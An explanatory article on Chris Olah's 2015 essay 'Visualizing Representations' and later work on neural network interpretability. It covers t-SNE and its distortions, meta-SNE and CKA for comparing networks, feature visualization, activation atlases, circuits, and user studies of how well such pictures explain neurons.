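# Chris Olah's 2015 essay "Visualizing Representations" and the use of visualization to understand neural networks

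## The essay and its background

*Visualizing Representations: Deep Learning and Human Beings* is an essay about neural networks, the kind of computer program behind most modern artificial intelligence. Chris Olah, a Canadian machine learning researcher, published it on his personal blog on 16 January 2015. Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and afterwards they often cannot tell how it arrives at its answers. Olah proposed to find out by drawing the intermediate versions of the data that a network computes on the way to an answer. He also argued that the drawings could help people understand data too complicated to take in unaided. The essay is an early work in what researchers now call interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Olah has since spent most of his career on that subject.

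### Two curves on a plane

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), an earlier post on the same blog, Olah writes a whole layer as $\tanh(Wx+b)$, where $x$ is the input, $W$ is the table of weights, $b$ is the list of constants, and tanh is applied to each number separately. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the network's outputs fit the examples.

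Both the earlier post and the essay start with two curves on a plane. The network receives a point's two coordinates and has to determine which curve the point lies on. A network with just an input layer and an output layer can only divide the plane with a straight line and assign each side to one curve. No straight line separates these two curves, so this network always gets some points wrong.

If a layer of two neurons, called a hidden layer, is added between the input and the output, each point on the plane produces two activations, which can be plotted as new coordinates. Replotting every point this way bends the plane. After training, the bend allows a straight line to separate the two curves, so the output layer can now tell them apart even though it still draws only straight lines. The replotted data are the hidden layer's representation. A layer's representation is the data with each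 input replaced by the list, or vector, of that layer's activations. The raw data count as the input layer's representation.

An even smaller example from the 2014 post shows how a hidden layer produces the bending. The inputs are single numbers, with class A in the middle of the number line and class B on both sides, so no single cut can separate the classes. After training, one neuron in a hidden layer of two switches on to the right of −½, and the other to the right of ½. The left part of B then gives "off, off", A gives "on, off", and the right part of B gives "on, on". Plotted on a plane, these outputs are three corners of a square, and a straight line can separate A's corner from the other two.

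For networks this small, visualization can even settle some questions conclusively. A tanh layer with two inputs and two neurons stretches and squashes the plane but never tears or folds it, provided that its weight matrix $W$ is invertible. So if one class forms a disc and the other a ring around it, the ring still surrounds the disc after any number of such layers, and no line can separate them. If $W$ is not invertible, the layer flattens the plane, and points of the disc and the ring land on top of each other. The network that Olah trained on this problem stalled at about 80% accuracy. A third hidden neuron makes the problem trivial, because the disc and the ring can move apart in the extra dimension.

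### When there are too many dimensions to look

Useful networks are much bigger than this. Olah's next example is MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so its pixel intensities are 784 numbers, which together specify a point in 784-dimensional space. The essay's network is tiny by 2015 standards, with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, but its representation still places each digit at a point in 100 dimensions, too many to plot. In serious computer vision, the input alone often has tens or hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

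Olah had tried cruder methods three months earlier, in *Visualizing MNIST* (2014). One was to plot the images using only two of their pixels. A well-chosen pair puts many of the zeros in one corner and many of the nines in another, but the plot hides most of the structure, and he admits that the small successes feel like luck. Measuring distances between images also helps less than one might hope. In his example, two similar digits are 4.53 apart and two very different ones are 12.0 apart, which is less than three times as far. Similar images can differ in so many small ways, pixel by pixel, that even they end up some distance apart.

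Dimensionality reduction is the family of methods that mathematicians and statisticians have built for this situation. Such a method turns vectors of many numbers into points on a plane or in space while keeping some chosen property of the data. Olah relies on two of them:

- PCA, principal component analysis, looks at the cloud of data from the angle that spreads the points out most. It is a linear projection, rather like a shadow. On raw MNIST its first direction sends ones to the left and zeros to the right, but much of the rest stays muddled.
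- t-SNE gives up on a faithful overall shape and tries to keep each point near its original neighbours. That makes it good at bringing out clusters.

Two dimensions cannot hold everything that 784 can, so every method loses one property of the data to preserve another. Which method is better depends on what one wants to know.

With tools like these, Olah could show MNIST before and after the hidden layer side by side. He drew both versions as graphs that link each image to its nearest neighbours. The ten digits are tangled together in the raw pixels and lie much further apart in the hidden layer. This is a modest discovery, because training pushes the network towards that separation, and anyone who knew that the network classified digits well could have guessed the result. The example does show that one can still look at a representation after moving from the two curves to a real dataset,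 though only through a method that distorts it.

### An internship at Google

Olah did most of the work for both posts as an intern in Google's deep learning research group, where his host was Jeff Dean, one of the company's best-known engineers. Olah had left the University of Toronto without a degree and was living on a Thiel Fellowship, which gave $100,000 to people under 20 to work on their own projects. Jay (2026) relays Dean's recollection of the hiring in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Dean had heard Olah give a talk at Google and asked for him. When the recruiters wanted to know which university Olah attended, Dean had to explain that he had a fellowship for dropping out and no right to work in the United States.

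Olah's colleagues in the group had just built one network that translated English into French and another that turned every article of the English Wikipedia into a vector, so he could visualize the representations of both in the essay. Working alone, he would have had little to visualize beyond the MNIST networks.

The essay was also the planned continuation of a series. *Visualizing MNIST* ends with a plan to cover representations of text, then networks themselves, then the "space" of networks, and the essay roughly follows that order. Olah later described the series more narrowly, as an attempt to understand networks through topology, the mathematics of shapes under stretching. In a comment posted under the name colah3 on the discussion thread *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), he lists both posts as follow-ups to the one from April 2014 and adds that, after a decade, he had not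 made much progress with that perspective.

Olah gives most credit for the style of the work to Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer who was then working on a textbook about neural networks. Olah says Nielsen persuaded him to take interactive visualization seriously as a way to understand deep learning, above all through notes on the designer Bret Victor. Victor builds prototypes in which people manipulate numbers and pictures directly instead of manipulating symbols. In his calculator prototype, the user drags an unknown quantity up and down until the answer is right, instead of writing an equation. In his working notes on Victor's project Kill Math, Nielsen argues that such a medium supplies new elementary operations to think with, much as decimal notation made arithmetic easier than it had been with Roman numerals.

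Nielsen's notes also contain a passage by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who suggests that there may be thoughts people cannot think, just as there are sounds they cannot hear. Victor responded to the passage in a 2013 talk, *Media for Thinking the Unthinkable*, saying that people build instruments for sounds they cannot hear and could do the same for thoughts they cannot think. Olah quotes Hamming and Victor at length, and says that Nielsen particularly influenced this part of the essay. These are probably the notes Olah had read, but they are undated, so this is not certain.

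### What was already there

Olah writes that visualizing representations had already become fairly common, and singles out a map by Andrej Karpathy at Stanford. For *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, Karpathy ran 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, through an image network and recorded 4,096 activations per photograph from one of its late layers. He then used t-SNE to arrange the photographs on a plane so that those with similar activations were close together. In one version, he marked the borders between neighbouring photographs in red wherever their activations were far apart, to warn viewers that the flat map hid those differences.

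Researchers had also made pictures of single neurons, which Yosinski, Clune and colleagues reviewed in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), a few months after Olah's essay. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues started from an arbitrary image and changed it step by step to increase a chosen neuron's activation. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus highlighted the parts of a photograph that made a neuron respond. What they saw led them to change the network's design, and the new design set a record on ImageNet. Yosinski and colleagues distinguish this work on individual neurons from the study of a layer as a group. Olah's essay belongs to the second kind, since its pictures show what a whole layer does to a whole dataset and rarely show what one neuron responds to.

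Olah describes his own contribution as "taking it really seriously and seeing where it goes", which is fair, if a little modest. He applied the technique to word embeddings (learned vectors that stand for words, with similar words close together), to Wikipedia and to the translation network. He also worked out what an interactive chart of thousands of points has to offer its reader, based on what he notes was three months' experience. He claims one method as his own, meta-SNE, which maps many networks at once, with each point standing for a whole representation, though he adds in a footnote that neuroscientists may use similar techniques.

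### Two theses and two black boxes

Olah's first thesis is that visualization can show what happens inside a neural network. The hidden layers hold successive versions of the data, and dimensionality reduction makes those versions visible. People who look at them will notice things about the network that they could not learn from its accuracy score. His best evidence is the translation network, where a quick plot surprised the people working with it.

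The second thesis is the reverse, that a neural network can help people understand data. Raw data are often too chaotic to understand even after dimensionality reduction, but a trained network has already transformed them into a simpler form, and a map of that form can reveal structure that people would otherwise miss. Olah compares the network to a telescope, and his main example is a map of Wikipedia. He considered this idea as important as the first and almost entirely unexplored.

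Olah connects the two through his conviction that nobody can understand a model without understanding the data it works on. He defends this view in a footnote against people who would prefer simpler models, such as support vector machines, an older method of classification. He argues that we understand support vector machines but not visual recognition. If a support vector machine could solve visual recognition, we would understand visual recognition, so it cannot, and neither can any other model that we really understand. Olah says that this is not a proof but that he is serious about the view. The second step is weak, because understanding how a method works in general is different from understanding what one trained instance of it has learned. In 2015, for example, researchers knew how to train a neural network but still could not say what a given network was doing.

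At the end of the essay, Olah distinguishes two "black boxes", systems whose workings nobody can see. The first is deep learning itself, because researchers do not know what happens between a network's input and its output. The second is any particular tool that somebody builds with deep learning to solve a problem. For example, if physicists use a network to sort particle collisions, they might get only its classifications and learn nothing about the collisions, even if a specialist could explain the network's layers. Olah proposes visualizing representations to address the first black box. He thinks the second is harder in some ways because tools are so diverse, but he sees a common obstacle in people's inability to picture high-dimensional structure, and the same visualizations might help with that. He expects machine learning to move from images and speech, which people understand, to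 kinds of data that they do not. He thinks user interfaces could determine whether people find a way to understand those data too or leave them to computers alone.

The only danger the essay raises is a loss of understanding. Olah's curiosity is evident in it, but he makes no argument about AI safety. He does not discuss harmful behaviour, loss of control, or the use of visualization to check whether a system is safe to deploy. He later came to hold such concerns, and in a 2021 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours he gave safety and curiosity as the two reasons for his research.

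Olah co-founded the online journal Distill in 2017, while he was at Google. He left Google in 2018 and then led the interpretability team at OpenAI. At the end of 2020 he left OpenAI with several colleagues to start Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and he has continued to work on interpretability there.

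## Maps of one layer and comparisons between networks

To map a layer, a researcher runs data through the network, collects the layer's vectors, reduces them to two dimensions, colours the points and inspects them. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues give a typical example in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016). They ran 2,000 MNIST test images through a trained network and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer as a vector of 1,000 numbers for each image. They placed the vectors on a plane with t-SNE, coloured each point by the digit in its image, and looked up the images behind points that seemed out of place. One was a 3 beside the cluster of 5s. The network had classified it as a 5, and a person might easily do the same.

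Only the t-SNE step is complicated. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, start by turning distances into probabilities. For each vector $x_i$, they compute how likely it would be to pick $x_j$ as its neighbour if the chance fell off with the distance between them, $d_{ij}$, along a bell curve:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

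The user sets the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50, which is roughly how many neighbours each point should have. The algorithm then finds the curve width $\sigma_i$ that gives each point that many neighbours, so the curve is narrow where the data are dense and wide where they are sparse. The perplexity is defined as $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the point's neighbour probabilities in bits. The algorithm then averages the probabilities in the two directions and divides by the number of points $n$, so $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$. This gives a table $P$ of how close every pair is.

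The points on the plane, whose distances from one another are $r_{ij}$, get a similar table, $Q$, but with a different curve:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{1/(1+r_{ij}^2)}{\sum_{k\neq l}1/(1+r_{kl}^2)}$$

This curve falls off more slowly than a bell curve, to compensate for the lack of room on a plane. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but only three can on a plane. The slower falloff lets moderately distant points move further apart on the map without much penalty.

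The algorithm then shifts the points step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two tables, which van der Maaten and Hinton measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$KL(P\|Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The penalty is large when the map separates two close neighbours, because $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ small, but it is small when the map puts two distant points next to each other. The final map can also depend on the random positions from which the search starts, so two runs on the same data may differ.

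### What Olah found

In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah maps sentence vectors from the English-to-French translation network that Ilya Sutskever and colleagues built in 2014. One part of the network reads an English sentence word by word and produces a single vector, and the other part produces the French sentence from that vector. The t-SNE map groups the sentences mainly by their first word, which is surprising because one might expect sentences with similar meanings to have similar vectors. Sentences that open with a quotation mark form a cluster, with smaller clusters inside it for those that continue with "I" or "We". Sentences starting with "This" and "That" mix together.

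Olah offers two explanations. He recorded the vector just before the network produced the first French word, so the vector may emphasize the information needed for that word. The first word may also be the hardest to translate, since for every later word the network can use the previous French word as a guide. He tested neither explanation. He mentions that Sutskever's group later fed the English sentences in backwards and got better results, but he does not say that the map prompted the change.

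Olah also proposes that such maps must let readers inspect single points and get an overview. His example is a map of word embeddings with a cluster of male names that nobody can find in a static picture, because the axes mean nothing and a dot's position does not identify its word. Labels that appear under the cursor identify the words, but a reader looking for the words for body parts might still have to try several hundred dots. Colouring the words by category gives the overview. Van der Maaten and Hinton had met both requirements on paper by drawing every MNIST digit at its place on the map. This works because the images are tiny, and Olah saw no good way to do the same for phrases without interactive graphics.

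Olah used PCA to study the overall shape of a representation. He trained an MNIST network with a hidden layer of five sigmoid neurons. A sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and most outputs end up near one end or the other. The five neurons push the data towards the 32 corners of a five-dimensional cube, so the PCA plot looks like the cube's shadow. ReLU neurons output zero for a negative sum and leave a positive sum unchanged. Many of their activations are exactly zero, so the points pile up at the origin and along the axes, and the plot looks like a set of spouts. Olah calls these shapes geometric fingerprints because they reveal the type of neuron. They are much clearer in layers with only a few neurons, so they probably help little with networks of practical size.

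### What t-SNE distorts

Much of what people normally read off a scatter plot is unreliable in a t-SNE map. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) demonstrated this with artificial data whose structure was known. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, the two looked about the same size on the map, because t-SNE adjusts its distance measure to the local density. When one pair among three clusters was five times as far apart as another pair, the map showed the difference only at the right perplexity. With 200 points in each cluster instead of 50, none of the perplexities tried showed it. Even 500 points of random noise formed striking clumps at a perplexity of 2.

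Olah wanted to see how a network transforms its data from layer to layer, but t-SNE can hide those changes. In *Visualizing the geometry of labeled high-dimensional data with spheres*, Zaharia, Potnis and colleagues (2021) used t-SNE to map the successive layers of a network that recognized MNIST digits with 99% accuracy. The maps separated the digits even in the raw images, and all the layers looked alike. They then fitted a sphere around each digit's points in the original space and drew the spheres in three dimensions, preserving their sizes, distances and overlaps as accurately as possible. These drawings show the digits moving apart from each layer to the next. However, they don't show individual points, and the method needs labelled data.

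Rauber and colleagues' measurements suggest that the problem is worst on easy data. They calculated the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that belonged to the same class as the point. For MNIST it was 89% for the raw pixels, 84% for the last hidden layer before training, and 98% for that layer after training. So a tidy map is poor evidence that a network has learned something, unless there is a map of the untrained network to compare it with. On SVHN, a harder collection of photographed house numbers, the t-SNE maps did show progress from layer to layer. The trained network's first hidden layer scored 53% and its last scored 67%, up from 21% before training.

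Maps made with t-SNE can also hide changes that happen during training. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) follows a network that learned to recognize the digit 1 only in its 14th pass through the training data, and the digit 7 only in its 21st. Both changes are hard to spot in the t-SNE maps, because all the points move whenever some of the data change. The maps also kept changing after the network had largely stopped. A well-chosen linear projection makes both changes obvious, because it can stay fixed while the data move.

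More recent work proves that some of these faults are unavoidable. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, build on the fact that adding the same constant $c$ to every squared distance leaves a t-SNE map unchanged. This follows from the formula for $p_{j|i}$:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2+c}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)=\exp\left(-\frac{c}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

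The first factor on the right is the same for all neighbours of $x_i$, so it cancels. Suppose points are 1 apart within clusters and 10 apart between clusters. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes these distances to about 100.005 and 100.5. They are now almost equal, but t-SNE draws the same map as before. The order of the distances is also unchanged, so each point still has the same nearest neighbours.

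Bergam and colleagues also added a single point at the centre of 400 others in 2,000 dimensions, and the map lost its two clear clusters. The new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. t-SNE also tends to place outliers among the other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other points, while t-SNE mixed them in.

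In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) consider random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are roughly equally far apart. They prove that the arrangement with the lowest possible $KL(P\|Q)$ puts nearly all the points in one tiny ball. This matters less in practice, because the algorithm usually stops at some other arrangement and readers can zoom in on a small ball. But even after zooming in, most points in the best arrangement have a close neighbour that was far away in the original data.

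Linderman and Steinerberger proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017) that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. Strong clusters should therefore appear on the map, but a clear cluster on the map may not correspond to a strong one in the data.

Olah's translation result holds up fairly well against all this. The algorithm was not given each sentence's first word, so it could not have produced the match between clusters and first words by itself. But Olah also writes that the first word *dominates* the representation, and a t-SNE map cannot support that claim about degree. He could have checked it by comparing distances in the original representation between sentences that share a first word and between sentences that do not.

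Rauber and colleagues used retraining to test an idea suggested by one of their maps. In their map of the house numbers, each digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on a light background and one of light digits on a dark background. They suspected that the network was learning this difference unnecessarily, so they removed it by converting the photographs to outlines and trained again. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points for a simple network and 0.65 for a better one.

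### Meta-SNE

Training the same network twice gives two different representations, and Olah learned little from looking at many maps side by side. Two networks may do the same thing even though one has its neurons in a different order or its whole representation rotated. These changes are isometries, which preserve all distances between points, so Olah compares distances rather than coordinates.

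To compare networks, Olah first calculates the distance between every pair of data points in the chosen layer of each network. He flattens the resulting table of distances into one long vector, so that each network becomes a single point in a high-dimensional space. He then applies t-SNE or another dimensionality reduction technique to these points. Geoffrey Hinton suggested the name meta-SNE for this method. Two networks should be close together on the resulting map if they represent the same data points as similar. Olah imagined researchers watching a network move across such a map during training and lowering the learning rate if it drifted towards earlier failures.

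For example, three data points might form a right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 in representation A. Representation B is A rotated, C is a triangle of a different shape, and 2A is A at double size.

| Representation | Points 1 and 2 | Points 1 and 3 | Points 2 and 3 | Distance from A | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3.16 | 1 | 4.09 | −0.83 |
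| 2A | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7.07 | 1 |

The distance between A and C is $\sqrt{(3-3)^2+(4-3.16)^2+(5-1)^2}\approx 4.09$. (The full table contains each pair twice, which only multiplies all these distances by $\sqrt{2}$.) Meta-SNE correctly treats A and B as identical, but it places A further from its own enlarged copy than from C, which has a different shape. A difference in scale therefore looks like a difference in structure.

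The scale of a neural network layer's activations often means very little. Gigante, Charles and colleagues point out in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019) that the next layer can magnify any difference in activation by having larger weights. In a ReLU network, doubling all of a layer's activations and halving the weights that follow leaves the output unchanged. The problem is smaller for sigmoid layers, whose activations stay between 0 and 1.

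Correlating the distances instead of subtracting them removes the problem, as the last column shows. Neuroscientists had been doing this for years. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who later worked on the sphere pictures with Zaharia, introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) with two colleagues in 2008. RSA also starts with a table of how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ in a brain area or model, then measures how similar two such tables are, typically by correlating them. Olah knew of the resemblance only secondhand. In the same footnote he passes on a reader's suggestion to use the Mantel test, an established statistical test for comparing distance tables.

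Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, has become a standard tool for comparing networks. It subtracts each neuron's average activation and then takes the inner product of every pair of data points, a measure of how far their vectors point the same way. If $K$ and $L$ are the resulting tables for two networks, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

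Like the correlation of the distances, CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, so A scores 1 with both B and 2A. A scores about 0.40 with C, although the correlation of their distances is strongly negative. Three points are far too few for either number to mean much, but the example shows that the similarity between two networks depends heavily on the measure. All these methods also discard the identity of the individual neurons, which is needed for the circuits research described later.

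### Do separately trained networks converge?

Olah hoped that meta-SNE would show whether two models with comparable results do similar things internally. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in answer to this question. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. In their main test, they gave images to vision models and the matching texts to language models, and compared how the two kinds of model arranged the same items. The arrangements in better language models were closer to those in the vision models.

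*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust such scores. More capable models usually have wider layers and more of them. CKA rises with width even for unrelated data if there are too few samples. Researchers also commonly report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a deeper model has more opportunities to score high by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which text went with which image and recalculated the best match. They counted only the part of the real score above a threshold set by the shuffled scores.

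Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they saw no systematic rise in the score with model size. A simpler measure, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common, kept its correlation of about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on how close they are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that performance is linked to similarity only in the overlap of nearest neighbours.

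*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes two differences. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It links all the items in a network's representation with the shortest possible set of connections and counts how many connections two networks share. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap also survived the correction and generally grew with model capability.

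You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared connections whose lengths differed. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a connection's weight to about 0.39, the average score fell to 35% of its original value, and the local measure fell to 39%. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, but their rise with model capability also faded as the test became stricter, both locally and globally. So the convergence extends beyond small neighbourhoods, but it mostly concerns which items belong together.

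This is a problem for meta-SNE because it compares the actual distances, the property on which these models agree least. Two networks could give most data points the same neighbours and still lie far apart on Olah's map. Comparing lists of nearest neighbours instead would probably be a better test of whether networks organize their data in the same way.

Even a robust overlap would not establish the philosophical part of the hypothesis, that networks have similar representations because they have discovered a single underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticizes that inference and warns that some of the similarity may be spurious. The shuffling test partly addresses the concern about spurious similarity, since the number of shared neighbours is well above chance. But networks could also agree because their training data and objectives are similar, and a measure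 of similarity alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

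## From maps of data to pictures of neurons and circuits

In March 2017 Olah announced that he would stop publishing machine learning articles on his blog and become a co-editor of Distill, a new online journal for visual and interactive articles on the subject. People had read his posts more than two million times, but for about a year he had doubted whether they counted as research. He thought his main contribution was combining an ability to draw with an understanding of machine learning, and he found it hard not to value explaining other people's discoveries less than making new ones. A journal could give such work academic standing and give collaborators proper credit, which on a personal blog goes mostly to the owner.

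Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), one of the journal's first articles, sets out the reasoning. Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts that make more work later. Research debt is the undone work of explaining and digesting ideas. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. If $N$ researchers all try to follow one another's work, each person's effort therefore grows roughly as $a+bN$, where $a$ is the effort of explaining and $b$ the effort of understanding. As the group grows, people specialize to limit this effort, and the field fragments. Extra effort spent on explaining can save readers much more effort in total. An average post on Olah's blog had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved about 30 hours.

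Olah and Carter describe notations and visualizations as user interfaces for ideas that help people think as well as learn. Their article cites Victor's talk on unthinkable thoughts and two essays by Nielsen, and Olah had already taken this view from Victor and Nielsen by 2015. Distill applied it by publishing web pages with interactive diagrams. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, for example, readers can change the perplexity and see how the map changes.

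In July 2021 the editors paused Distill for a year and said they might extend the pause indefinitely. The volunteers who ran the journal were burning out, and the editors had come to doubt that authors needed a journal when they could publish such articles themselves.

### Making an image for a neuron

A t-SNE map shows which inputs a layer represents as similar, but not which property makes them similar. Feature visualization tries to show the property itself, by making an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The method goes back to Erhan's work of 2009. Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published the best-known version in Distill in November 2017. It solves an optimization problem:

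$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,\big[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation for the image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The procedure changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed, unlike training, which changes the weights. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the bracketed quantity, and nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it. It then repeats the calculation and the nudge on the new image.

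Adjusting an image step by step to activate a neuron, without constraints, usually produces a fine, noisy pattern that activates the neuron strongly but that people can't interpret. A penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels reduces this noise. Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step also helps, because only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes can build up. These constraints make the images readable, but the researcher's choice of constraints partly determines what the images look like.

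The same procedure works for a combination of neurons. A researcher picks a direction $v$ in the layer's activation space and looks for an image whose activation vector $h$ points that way. The obvious quantity to maximize is the dot product $h\cdot v$, but it can reward a long vector that points somewhere else. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), which Olah co-wrote, therefore uses

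$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^n}$$

which is the dot product multiplied $n$ times by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Suppose $v=(1,0)$. The vector $(3,4)$ has a dot product of 3 with $v$ and beats $(2.5,0)$, although only the second points in the right direction. With $n=1$ the scores become 1.8 and 2.5, and the second wins.

### From single images to an atlas

These pictures brought back a problem from the 2015 essay, where Olah wanted readers to see the forest as well as the trees. A picture of one activation vector shows only a single tree. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* makes the same comparison and addresses the problem by putting the pictures on a map like Karpathy's, which it cites as a model.

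The network is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. It applies the same neurons to every patch of an image, so each patch has its own activation vector. The atlas takes one random patch from each of a million ImageNet photographs and records a vector of perhaps 512 numbers for it. UMAP, a method with similar aims to t-SNE, arranges the million vectors on a plane. The atlas then divides the plane into a grid, averages the vectors in each cell, and shows a feature visualization of each average.

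In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads in one corner give way to fur, then legs, then bare ground, then beaches and water. Other regions hold text, people and fruit. Comparing atlases shows how categories form from layer to layer. In the middle of the network, the activations that support "fireboat" lie in separate regions for windows, cranes and water, and the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly. Sand and water also have separate regions there but share one in a late layer. The atlas also explains why adding a picture of a baseball changes the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

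The atlas can only show what occurs in the sampled photographs. A path that looks smooth on it, such as from water to rocky cliffs, may not be smooth in the original activation space. Errors in the projection also affect the atlas. If the projection puts two very different activations in one cell, their average may be a vector that no photograph produces, but feature visualization will still make a picture of it.

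### Features, circuits and universality

*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, which Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues published in Distill in March 2020, moved from maps of whole layers to single neurons and the weights between them. It makes three claims:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in activation space, and often to individual neurons.
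- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can read as meaningful computations.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks do different tasks. This is universality.

The authors called the claims speculative and modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which turned out to be false.

The best example in "Zoom In" is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, each at its own orientation. Feature visualizations of these neurons show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. As a curve rotates, the activation of one neuron falls and that of the neuron for the next orientation rises. As one would expect of a curve detector, each neuron has positive weights from earlier detectors whose orientation matches its own curve, and negative weights from those with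 the opposite orientation. In another circuit, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate paths that inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to both.

Universality is close to the question Olah had hoped to answer with meta-SNE, but the evidence is different. The authors looked for the same recognizable neurons, such as curve detectors, in several image networks. They considered universality the least certain of the three claims.

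The new approach depends on information that meta-SNE discards. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a cat produces the activations (1, 0) and a car (0, 1). Rotating the representation by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) for the cat and (−0.71, 0.71) for the car. The distance between the two points is still $\sqrt2$, so meta-SNE treats the two versions as identical. Before the rotation, each neuron has a clear meaning, and a researcher can look at which weights feed the car neuron. That is no longer possible after the rotation, because both neurons respond to both the cat and the car.

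A rotation can also produce activations that the network itself could not. ReLU acts on each neuron separately and never outputs a negative number, so a ReLU layer could not produce the −0.71. This gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. Meta-SNE can still show whether two networks organize their data alike, but it cannot show how either network computes its result.

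### Can people use the pictures?

Researchers had published many striking feature visualizations before anyone measured whether they helped people understand a network's neurons. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with a prediction task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The example images were either feature visualizations or ordinary ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline.

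In the first experiment, ten participants answered correctly 82% of the time with the feature visualizations and 92% with the photographs. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Photographs again did better in a second experiment with 23 people, and experts did no better than laypeople. When participants saw just one example image, the scores fell to 65% with visualizations and 73% with photographs. Units that the 2017 article presented as especially interpretable did not do significantly better than randomly chosen ones, so cherry-picking does not explain much.

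The optimized images carry information, but less than a handful of photographs. The comparison is slightly unfair to them because the new photographs came from the same collection as the example photographs. It also tests only whether participants can predict a neuron's response. If a neuron detects wheels and all the example photographs show cars, a participant can correctly choose the photograph of a car without knowing that the wheels matter. Olah and his co-authors had recommended optimized images because they can separate what causes a neuron to respond from whatever usually accompanies it.

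Larger networks did not make the task easier. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from one million to 400 million images. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest. Photographs were again more helpful than feature visualizations in every network.

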